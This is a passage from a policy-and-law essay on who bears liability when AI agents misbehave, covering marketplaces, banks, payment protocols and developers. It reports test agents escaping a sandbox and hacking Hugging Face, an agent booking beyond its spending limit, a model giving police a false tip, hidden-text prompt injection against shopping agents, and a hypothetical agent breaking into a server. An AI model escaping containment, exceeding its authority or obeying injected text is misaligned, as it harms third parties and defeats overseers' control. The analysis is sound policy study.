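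Amazon, however, stores every listing in its shop, so it can search them for hidden instructions and remove the sellers responsible, whichever agents its customers use. Sellers will also write honest descriptions designed to appeal to agents, so it may be hard to say where ordinary persuasion ends, though white text on a white background is an easier case.

Refusing access also creates security risks. After Amazon objected, Comet kept shopping through the same pages as human customers, without identifying itself as an agent. A separate interface for agents, with verified identities and spending limits, could be safer than a ban that agents evade, as long as Amazon could still block an agent that was under attack.

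### The marketplace and the agent platform compared

| Test | Marketplace | Agent platform |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the action in time | Yes, but may not know that an agent is acting | Yes, with the customer's request |
| Can stop it | Yes, and can often cancel the order afterwards | Yes, before the agent clicks "buy" |
| Can tell harmful from harmless | Well for odd quantities and hidden text, poorly for what the customer wanted | Fairly well, unless hidden text has misled the agent |
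| Is hard to bypass | Partly, since an agent can pose as a person or shop elsewhere | No, the customer can use another agent |
| Has reason to act and means to pay | Ample money, but also a reason to block harmless rivals | Reputation, but it also wants to complete purchases, and a start-up may have little money |

The agent platform should usually be responsible for catching misunderstood requests. Perplexity's servers receive the page and send back instructions, so Perplexity has a chance to compare each step with what the customer asked for, even though this did not amount to "access" under the hacking law. The marketplace is better placed to deal with dishonest listings and agents whose providers don't care what the agents buy.

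The two companies could also share a little information. If the agent sent the customer's $20 limit along with her order for paper towels, Amazon could automatically reject a $90 basket, as a broker rejects an order that exceeds a credit limit. This would require the agent to identify itself and Amazon to let it in.

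## Banks and card networks when an agent pays

A marketplace can refuse an agent's order, and a bank or card company can refuse to pay for it. Banks already stop payments that look suspicious, and the law makes them cover some of the losses when a thief's payment goes through. Whether they must also cover an agent's mistake depends on how the customer paid and what access she gave the agent.

Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a hotel room in Chicago for one night at under $300. The agent books a non-refundable room at $900, using payment details she gave it earlier. The hotel is genuine and has held the room for her. She sees the charge the next morning and asks her bank for the money back.

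### If she paid by credit card

US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of her credit card to $50, and the card networks' own rules reduce it to zero. But the protection does not apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", as the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains. Actual authority is the permission she gave, which was limited to $300. Apparent authority is what other people could reasonably infer from her conduct. The hotel received a valid card number from an agent she had chosen, and had no reason to suspect a limit. Her card issuer has to prove that the use was authorised, and it probably could.

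She can also dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If she succeeds, the issuer refunds her and recovers the money from the hotel through a chargeback, the card networks' procedure for reversing a payment. Her case is weak, since the hotel offered the room the agent booked. However, *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, warns that customers who dislike an agent's choice will be tempted to describe it as a failure of delivery. It adds that merchants bear the loss in practice. A large hotel chain may be able to pass that loss to the agent platform by contract, but a small hotel probably can't. A merchant with too many chargebacks may also face penalties or lose its ability to take cards.

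So either the customer or the hotel will probably lose $900. The hotel did nothing wrong, and the company whose agent ignored the limit may pay nothing.

### If the money came from her bank account

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rules, Regulation E, cover debit cards and electronic bank transfers. If a thief takes money from a customer's account, she loses at most $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if she reports it within 60 days. After that there is no limit. As with credit cards, the bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised.

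The Act defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody else starts "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition, which National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act* quotes, excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" a card, code or other means of access. She gave the agent her details, so the whole $900 is probably outside the Act's protection, even though the agent had no actual authority to spend that much. The same would be true if she lent her debit card to a nephew to buy a pizza and he bought a games console.

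An AI agent is not a "person", but that is unlikely to help her. A court might treat the agent as her tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Comet, in which case she made the transfer herself. Or it might treat the agent's provider, to which she gave her details, as the person who made the transfer.

The exclusion ends when she tells the bank that the agent may no longer make payments. If she tells it on Tuesday and the agent books another room on Wednesday, the bank must treat that booking as unauthorised.

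Goodwin considers liability between customers and banks largely settled, while the Consumer Bankers Association calls it unclear. For bank transfers, the wording of the Act supports Goodwin's view. The credit card rule is less clear, because apparent authority depends on the circumstances.

Businesses have less protection. Under the state laws that govern wire transfers and commercial payments, a bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the customer is generally liable for the payment even if nobody authorised it.

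The woman could still bring a claim against the agent's provider for ignoring her instructions. But the overspending came to only $600, and participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many people would pursue small claims. Suing is expensive, and many online services make customers accept arbitration clauses that rule out group lawsuits. Other claims will be harder to prove than hers. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags.

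At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). New York's financial regulator may find it easier to act against banks than against AI providers, because it licenses banks. In *New York's Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*, Ashurst Perkins Coie expects the regulator to look to the licensed firm behind a product instead of the software that chose it, though the regulator has not settled its position.

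### If a web page deceived the agent

Suppose a criminal has hidden instructions for AI agents in a travel page, a kind of prompt injection that also threatens shopping agents. The result depends on what the instructions make the agent do.

It might tell the agent to reveal the woman's bank details, which the criminal then uses to transfer $900 to himself. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation E, addresses a similar case in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. They explain that a consumer has not "furnished" access if a criminal tricks her into giving out account information, and that the bank may not hold her carelessness against her. The bank would therefore probably have to refund all but $50 if she reported the theft promptly. The bank could object that the criminal deceived her software and not her, but she did not choose to give him access in either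 case.

The hidden text might instead lead the agent to pay $900 to a hotel that does not exist. The bank can then argue that the exclusion applies, because the payment came from the agent and she did give the agent access. She may well lose the money if the agent paid by bank transfer, but she has a good claim if it used her credit card, because she never got the room. If the criminal has vanished, the company that processed his card payments may have to bear the loss.

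To the customer, fraud through a hijacked agent is almost the same as fraud through a stolen password. The CFPB last updated its answers on unauthorised payments in 2021, with human victims in mind. It could state that a payment is unauthorised if a criminal took control of the agent that made it, which would give banks a reason to look for hijacked agents as well as stolen passwords.

### Replacing the final click

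A person who books a hotel online sees the price before clicking "pay". Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that many shoppers want to keep that step, while payment companies are competing to set the standards for payments without it. The companies replace it with spending limits, restricted credentials and signed records of what the customer allowed.

A spending limit of $300 would have stopped the Chicago booking without anyone interpreting her request. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that existing payment practices look robust against errant agents, partly because a purchase above the customer's credit limit would fail. That seems too optimistic, because a bank sets a credit limit according to how much it will lend, and a $5,000 limit wouldn't stop a $900 mistake. The customer needs a limit for the particular task, and even that won't stop the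 agent from booking a $290 room in the wrong city.

A single-use credential is a substitute card number that works for one purchase, so a thief who steals it afterwards can't use it. Payment companies can also tie a credential to one agent. Mastercard's Agent Tokens link a particular agent to a customer's account and to the permissions the customer has given it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

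Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, adds signed records, which it calls mandates. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the document. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways of using mandates. If the customer is present, she sees the finished order and signs it. If she isn't, the process works roughly like this:

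1. The agent writes out the limits for the task, such as one night in Chicago for at most $300.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no AI model behind it, shows her the limits, and she signs them.
3. The agent finds a room, and the hotel signs an offer that states the price.
4. The agent signs the order and the payment with its own key.
5. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment against her limits before releasing them, and the hotel checks the order before accepting it.

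A $900 booking should fail at the last step. If a company let it through anyway, the records would show that the company had ignored a limit. Those records would be much better evidence than the woman's memory of what she typed.

The process is weakest at the start, because the agent writes the limits that she signs. Suppose she wanted to spend $300 in total on three nights, but the agent wrote "$300 per night" and she didn't notice. A $900 booking would then pass every check, and the signed record would be evidence against her. She might read the limits more carefully than a coder reads permission prompts, since they are short and concern her own money, but some people will sign whatever appears. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, also lists manipulating a mandate's contents as one of an attacker's possible goals.

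| Substitute | What it can prove in a dispute | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Whether the payment was within the limit | That she wanted the purchase |
| Credential tied to one agent | Which agent's credential paid, and from which account | That the agent followed her instructions |
| Signature on a finished order | That someone with her key approved that order at that price | That she read it |
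| Signature on limits set in advance | What the agent was allowed to buy | What she first asked for, or how she understood the limits |

AP2 keeps the customer's conversation with her agent private, so the bank sees the signed limits but not the request behind them. This protects her privacy, but it leaves the most useful evidence about a misunderstanding with the agent's provider, which may be the company she is complaining about.

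### What the schemes' rules say about liability

AP2 supplies evidence that others can use to resolve disputes. PayPal, which is adopting the protocol, says accountability will rest with "real-world entities such as the user, merchant or the issuer". Those examples do not include the company that supplies the agent.

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. According to Goodwin, Visa's rules require a company that offers agent payments to register with the network, authenticate the customer's instructions, enforce controls that match those instructions and keep records. Compliance should protect the company from Visa's fines, but customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

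The rules are less favourable to the customer. TinyFish's *Who Pays to Unwind It*, a newsletter from a company that sells agent software, says the rules hold cardholders responsible for what their agents do. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* adds that Visa requires cardholders to acknowledge this responsibility. This acknowledgement can't remove a customer's rights under federal statute, but a bank could cite it as evidence that she authorised the agent.

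When a bank files a chargeback, it must choose a reason code, such as the one for goods that never arrived. According to TinyFish, Visa's and Mastercard's public dispute guides have no code for an agent that misunderstood its user and no place in the file for the signed permission. A customer could therefore have a perfect record of her $300 limit but no standard way to submit it. Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, told Payments Dive that "the rules here are not fully formed yet".

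The networks have made more progress on identifying agents. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their messages to merchants, and a signature is harder to fake than the browser label Comet sent to Amazon. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are also developing a shared "know-your-agent" protocol with the payment company Ant International.

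### Britain makes firms pay for payments that customers approved

The UK has tested what payment firms do when they have to cover payments their own customers approved. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, for example by posing as a builder or the police. UK consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Firms that had joined a voluntary code reimbursed 68% of their customers' losses that year, while most other firms reimbursed far less.

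Since October 2024, reimbursement has been compulsory. The customer's bank must normally refund her within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the firm that received the money pays half of the refund. Before then, receiving firms generally paid nothing, even if a criminal had opened an account with them to collect the money.

The bank can deduct up to £100 from each claim, and can refuse to pay a customer who did not take enough care. It can't do either if a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect herself. The scheme does not cover transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a person's own accounts, or ordinary disputes with a seller.

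Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, found that the share of scam losses that firms reimbursed rose from 54% to 65% in the scheme's first year. The regulator's own figure for the first 18 months is higher, at 88% or £316 million, because it counts only claims that qualify under the scheme (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

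Losses also fell. The value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year, and the number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics couldn't compare them with firms the rule didn't cover. Its best evidence is that fraud fell most at the firms that stood to lose the most money. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, so this pattern may exaggerate the rule's effect.

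Interviews with the firms support this explanation. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code said its chief executive ordered a review after seeing the likely bill. The firm built new fraud-detection models, held riskier payments for checking and watched incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Other firms hired specialists to talk to customers who were about to pay a criminal. Several had already been improving their controls, but said the rule helped them justify the expense.

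### Blocked payments and careless customers

Payment firms object to this kind of liability for two main reasons. It could lead them to block legitimate payments, and customers who expect a refund may become careless, a problem economists call moral hazard.

The evaluation found more delays and warnings, mainly for riskier transfers and customers, but little sign of serious wider harm, and use of the payment system kept growing. It gives no total for the legitimate payments that firms blocked, which is the most important figure for judging whether they block too many. The estimated net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year, after firms' costs of £44 million to £56 million, does not account for those payments.

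The evidence on careless customers is more reassuring, though not conclusive. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, but they also said the standard was hard to apply, so the low figure doesn't prove that the other customers were careful. The stronger evidence is that only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme in January 2025, so most could not have become careless because of it. That may change as more of them learn of it. Confirmed false claims accounted for 0.5% of claims by value, though a few firms suspected there were more.

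Criminals may also have moved to payments outside the scheme, such as international transfers, where losses rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the scheme caused all of that increase, its net result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even after counting probable savings on scams that victims had not yet reported. Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees also objected that online platforms and telecoms companies, where many scams begin, do not share the cost. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use, and its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation on the scheme for December 2026.

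The scheme would not have covered the $900 hotel room, even if the woman had lived in London and paid by bank transfer, because nobody defrauded her. The fake hotel is a harder case because the scheme protects consumers who are tricked into authorising a payment, and here the criminal tricked her agent.

The British results are more encouraging about hijacked agents than about mistaken ones. A fraudulent payment leaves clues in the receiving account, which may be new or may pass money on within minutes. An honest hotel's account looks the same whether or not the guest wanted the room. If US banks had to pay for mistaken bookings, better fraud detection would not help them much, so they would probably ask customers to confirm more purchases or stop agents from using their cards.

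### How banks and card networks do on the five tests

A bank can see and decline a payment before the money leaves the account, but it usually can't see what the customer asked for. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that banks built their fraud checks for people, not for agents using a customer's own credentials. A bank may mistake an agent that makes six bookings at three in the morning for a thief, or mistake a thief for a customer's agent.

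Card issuers can reverse payments later, while bank transfers are much harder to undo. In the UK, sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims from the accounts that criminals had used.

A bank that sees only an amount and a hotel's name is poor at recognising when an agent has misunderstood the customer. If the bank also has a signed limit of $300, it can catch almost every payment that exceeds it, as a broker can with a credit limit. It still won't know whether the room should have been refundable unless the customer specified that.

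An agent can't spend from a bank account without the bank, but it may be able to pay another way. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees could choose new payment systems with fewer customer protections, such as those based on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value). Banks have a commercial interest in that warning, but the growth in British losses outside the reimbursement scheme suggests the risk is real. A customer should at least be able to forbid her agent to use a payment method that gives her no right to dispute a purchase.

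Banks can usually afford to pay for an agent's mistakes, and card networks can fine or expel companies that break their rules, but they don't always have a strong reason to act. A US bank that can pass the loss to its customer, or to a merchant such as a hotel, has little to gain from checking the agent's limits. It would have a reason to check if it had to cover the loss whenever it approved a payment above a limit it had received. The bank wouldn't have to guess what the customer meant.

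## The Hugging Face break-in and the case for holding developers liable

Banks, marketplaces and cloud hosts see an agent's action only when the request reaches them. The model developer influences the action much earlier, by training the model that chooses it. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of agents it was running itself.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models. Agents running on those models got out of a test environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents attacked the site over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents reached five customers'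 datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, data or applications.

OpenAI had trained the models, ran the system the agents worked in and gave them their task, so it was developer, platform operator and deployer at once. That makes the case more like Knight Capital's, where a broker's own system failed, than PocketOS's, where each company could blame another. The case may settle what a developer owes the public for its own experiments, but it can't settle what a developer owes when a customer it has never met deploys the agent.

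The break-in offers some evidence about how well developers would notice a customer's agent misbehaving. OpenAI could have watched everything its agents did, yet by its own account it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. A developer has much less information about what an agent does when a customer runs it. But California says that during testing OpenAI leaves out or removes some safeguards that it builds into its public models. Customers' agents should therefore be less likely to attack anyone, so the break-in is weak evidence of how often they will.

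### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains two claims.

One claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. But it alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

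The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct, such as polluting a river, that interferes with rights a whole community shares. California argues that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet.

The state alleges that companies developing AI models have an ordinary duty to do so safely, transparently and lawfully, "like any business", and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from their experiments. The California Attorney General's Office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A company that stores explosives has a similar duty to control its own dangerous activity. Since the case concerns OpenAI's own tests, the court doesn't have to decide whether a developer must also police its customers, as a gatekeeper would.

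OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. The complaint says the agents' other targets included foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own internal systems. Earlier incidents would help the state prove that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, but the total doesn't show how many happened before July or how serious they were. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

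California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, give up its profits from the practices and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of those penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control against both defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted one misleading statement to each of a million users, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. The court orders may matter more, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models. None of these remedies would compensate Hugging Face for its losses.

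OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

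Pointing out that other labs have the same problem is a weak legal defence, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugboats had them. The defence would be stronger if no lab could prevent such incidents even with reasonable care. A negligence claim would then fail, and the victim would bear the loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is still an adequate theory of liability if careful use of agents can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

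### A crime without a criminal

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, applies to people who gain access intentionally. Prosecutors would have had an obvious case under it if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face by hand. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that intent is hard to prove when an agent acts by itself. A court can't convict the agent, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted to enter Hugging Face's computers.

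The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable under current law. An employee who hacks a competitor, for example, is liable herself, even if her employer was careful. If an agent does the same thing, the victim can't sue the agent and has to show that the developer or the deployer was at fault. If both took reasonable care, there may be nobody to sue.

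This gap doesn't exist if someone wanted the break-in, since a person who tells an agent to hack a rival has the necessary intent. Schneier's proposal to treat an agent like its deployer's employee would also narrow the gap, at least for civil claims against the deployer.

Despite Weil's warning, victims can still bring an ordinary negligence claim against a careless company. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a Senate hearing on 30 September at which Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, said state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both be used to hold AI companies to account. He thought judge-made law was flexible enough for new situations, but he also encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. The two positions are compatible because even a flexible negligence rule requires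 proof that somebody was careless.

Negligence claims have other limits. American courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses, and a hacked company may not have suffered any injury or broken equipment. The federal hacking law lets some victims sue, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. That exclusion protects software makers from hacking lawsuits over ordinary bugs, and it would probably also protect a developer that carelessly trained a model to be too ready to break into other people's computers.

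### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. A California company could hardly disclaim responsibility for its chatbot, as Air Canada tried to do.

The law doesn't create a new claim, however, so the victim still has to prove whatever her existing claim requires. The defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that another company was more at fault. In the storage example, the model developer and the software firm could still blame each other, but not the agent.

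Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in a suit dated 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit rests on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes such access. The nonprofit is also relying on Assembly Bill 316, which should stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted alone. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

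The nonprofit still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which raises a problem similar to proving intent. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. The court may have to decide whether that knowledge is enough, or whether OpenAI had to know that the agents were entering another company's computers. OpenAI may also question the nonprofit's right to sue, because the nonprofit doesn't own the computers that the agents entered.

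### The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules

The Trump administration argues that existing liability law works better than new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, takes the same view.

A good argument for this approach is that a company that expects to pay for accidents can choose its own safeguards, and it knows its models best, whereas a regulator has to predict which safeguards will work. But this approach depends on victims being able to win in court. If hacking law requires intent and negligence law excuses careful companies, creators are not liable for everything they build. Bessent's principle is closer to strict liability than to current law, so it supports passing a new liability statute, although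 the administration presents it as a reason not to change the law.

Lawsuits are also slow. Developers will replace their models many times in the years that a case like the Florida one against Tesla takes.

The administration has also taken steps outside the courts. On 29 September, AI executives signed a commitment at the White House to "layers of controls and audits", and President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". On 9 October, a new White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. Stanciuc notes that by then Anthropic had disclosed that its models gave the police a false tip during a test.

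These promises could have legal consequences. California's unfair competition claim depends partly on the difference between what OpenAI said about its testing and what it did. If a company signs a public commitment and ignores it, another attorney general could make a similar argument. Companies' lawyers may therefore advise them to promise less.

### Three proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley announced on 29 September that it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. The bill would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes both civil and criminal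 liability for developers and for operators, the people or businesses that run the agents.

Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk. But Stanciuc describes the bill as making developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. That is closer to negligence, because a developer could be liable for a risk it should have discovered but didn't.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of her CLAIM Act in October. The bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) says in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties like PocketOS's rental firms, which had no contract with Anthropic, might benefit.

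The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, also favours strict liability, but only for disasters. Its model bill, which the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises, would apply if an AI model caused any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury to at least 500
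- at least $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Only developers of the most powerful general-purpose models would be strictly liable. The bill defines these models partly by the computing used to train them, which must exceed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Deployers, cloud hosts and ordinary users would be exempt from the new liability, though a victim could still sue them for negligence. A developer could not use its contracts to make another company pay the damages it owes. As in California, it could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own.

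The institute compares developing such models to blasting and storing explosives, activities that remain dangerous even when people take precautions. The comparison fits the Hugging Face case fairly well, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills. It fits less well for a model used to sort invoices, which may be one reason the bill applies only after a catastrophe.

### One damaged server

Suppose a five-person marketing firm licenses a large developer's model and builds an agent to collect prices from public websites. A garden-supply wholesaler's website blocks the agent. Nobody told the agent to get around blocks, but it breaks into the wholesaler's server and corrupts the data. Repairs and lost sales cost the wholesaler $400,000. The wholesaler has no contract with the marketing firm or the developer.

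Under the Hawley–Murphy bill as Hawley describes it, the wholesaler would have to prove that at least one of them was reckless. Its case against the marketing firm would be good if the agent had already forced its way into two other sites and the firm had left it running, but weak if this was the first break-in.

The developer would probably be reckless if its own tests had shown that the model often broke into sites that blocked it, and it had released the model unchanged. If further training had cut the failure rate in those tests from 8% to 1%, jurors could reasonably disagree about whether releasing the model was still reckless. A developer that had never tested for the problem might escape liability because it didn't know about the risk, but this would be much less likely if the law required reasonable limits, as Stanciuc reports.

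Under Trahan's draft, the wholesaler could recover the $400,000 from the developer without proving that anyone was careless, even if the developer's testing had been thorough. The wholesaler would still have to show that the model caused the damage, and it would need the marketing firm's records to do so.

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the wholesaler would get nothing, because its $400,000 loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. If the same model did the same damage to 2,500 servers within a year, the losses would reach $1 billion and the developer would apparently have to compensate every victim, but with one victim fewer it would owe nothing under the bill. The two sides would also argue about whether corrupted data and lost sales count as property damage.

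| | Hawley–Murphy bill | Draft CLAIM Act | Future of Life Institute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have to pay | Developers and operators | Developers | Developers of the most powerful models |
| Fault the victim must prove | Recklessness, or a failure to set reasonable limits | None | None |
| Harm it addresses | Hacking by agents | Harm to third parties | Catastrophes |
| The wholesaler's $400,000 | Depends on what each company knew or should have done | The developer pays | No claim under the bill |

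The proposals can be combined. For example, Congress could adopt the institute's rule for catastrophes and the Hawley–Murphy bill for smaller break-ins. All three proposals differ from the EU's product liability directive and the AI LEAD Act, a separate Senate bill, both of which treat AI systems as products that may be defective.

### What developers control and what they know

The main reason to hold developers liable is that they train the model. An improvement in training, such as the one that made Anthropic's later models less destructive in tests, protects the customers of every business that uses the new model. The marketing firm can restrict its own agent, but it can't retrain the model.

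Developers also know more than outsiders about their models' flaws. Before California investigated, outsiders knew of 27 times OpenAI had lost control of its agents, while OpenAI knew of more than 80. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence about design and safety decisions is inside the developer's labs. Courts can order a developer to hand over documents, but California says that even an attorney general with subpoenas received very little. A victim such as a garden-supply wholesaler would probably get no more.

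The third reason is money. A large developer can pay $400,000 easily, whereas a five-person firm may go bankrupt.

One argument against holding developers liable is that they often don't know the circumstances that make an agent's action harmful. Security companies, for example, attack their clients' computers with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The commands may be identical to those in a real attack, and the permission is in a contract that the developer never sees. A developer held strictly liable for its agents' actions might refuse to let them do any such work, leaving its customers less secure.

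That is a serious objection to making developers judge each command, but a weaker one to holding them responsible for how a model generally behaves. A developer doesn't need to know anything about the wholesaler to test whether its model breaks into sites when asked only to collect prices. It could also verify the identity of security companies and give them a less restricted version of the model.

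Holding developers liable may also make deployers careless. If the wholesaler can always collect from the developer, it has little reason to sue the marketing firm, which may then supervise its agent less closely. The developer could charge careless customers more or cut them off, but only if it can identify them. The Hawley–Murphy bill handles this problem better because it keeps deployers liable for their own recklessness.

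A recklessness rule has a different weakness, since it could discourage internal testing. Liability depends on what the developer knew, so any problem a test reveals may later help a plaintiff. Boone notes that Bonta's complaint already cites a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Strict liability removes this reason to avoid testing, because ignorance is no defence and a developer saves money by finding dangerous behaviour early. Congress could also bar plaintiffs from using incident reports to prove fault, just as courts usually bar them from using repairs made after an accident.

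### What liability would cost small developers

Strict liability would be harder on small developers than on large ones, even if their models were just as safe. Suppose one agent session in a million causes a $400,000 loss. A developer would then have to collect 40 cents per session to cover its claims.

A developer with 100 million sessions a month would face about 100 claims, or $40 million, which is a large but fairly predictable bill. A developer with 100,000 sessions would collect $40,000 a month and face one claim every ten months on average. If the first claim came in the second month, the developer would be $320,000 short. It would need insurance, and an insurer with little data on the company's model would probably charge well over 40 cents a session.

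The institute avoids most of this by exempting smaller models and startups. Trahan's draft could affect small developers more, depending on whom it treats as a developer. For example, a startup that adapts a larger company's model for dentists might be liable for behavior that the larger company trained into the model.

Careful customers might also pay the same 40 cents as careless ones, which is the problem Hamdani raised about gatekeepers. But without liability, the wholesaler, which never chose to use the agent, pays the whole $400,000. Spreading the loss among the people who benefit from agents seems fairer to me, as long as small developers can buy insurance.

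Some Republican senators at the September hearing had a broader worry that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed the need to keep competing. Liability would cost American developers money, and a US court may struggle to collect from a Chinese developer. But American businesses also lose money when a model breaks into their servers, and without liability they would bear that loss themselves.

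### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can correct a fault or stop serving the model. It loses that power if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. People can then download the open-weight model, change it, remove its safeguards and run it without telling the developer. If the developer later discovers a dangerous behavior, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

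The hardest case for developer liability is an open-weight model whose safeguards the user has removed. Suppose the marketing firm had downloaded such a model and paid a consultant to remove its refusals before the agent attacked the wholesaler. Making the original developer pay seems harsh when the firm disabled the developer's protection. Developers might also stop publishing weights, and small firms and university researchers would then lose models they can examine and run cheaply.

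But a developer knows before publication that it can't take the model back, so it has more reason to be careful then, much as a company would test an implant more thoroughly than a product it could easily recall. If people routinely remove safeguards within days, the developer should also test the model without them.

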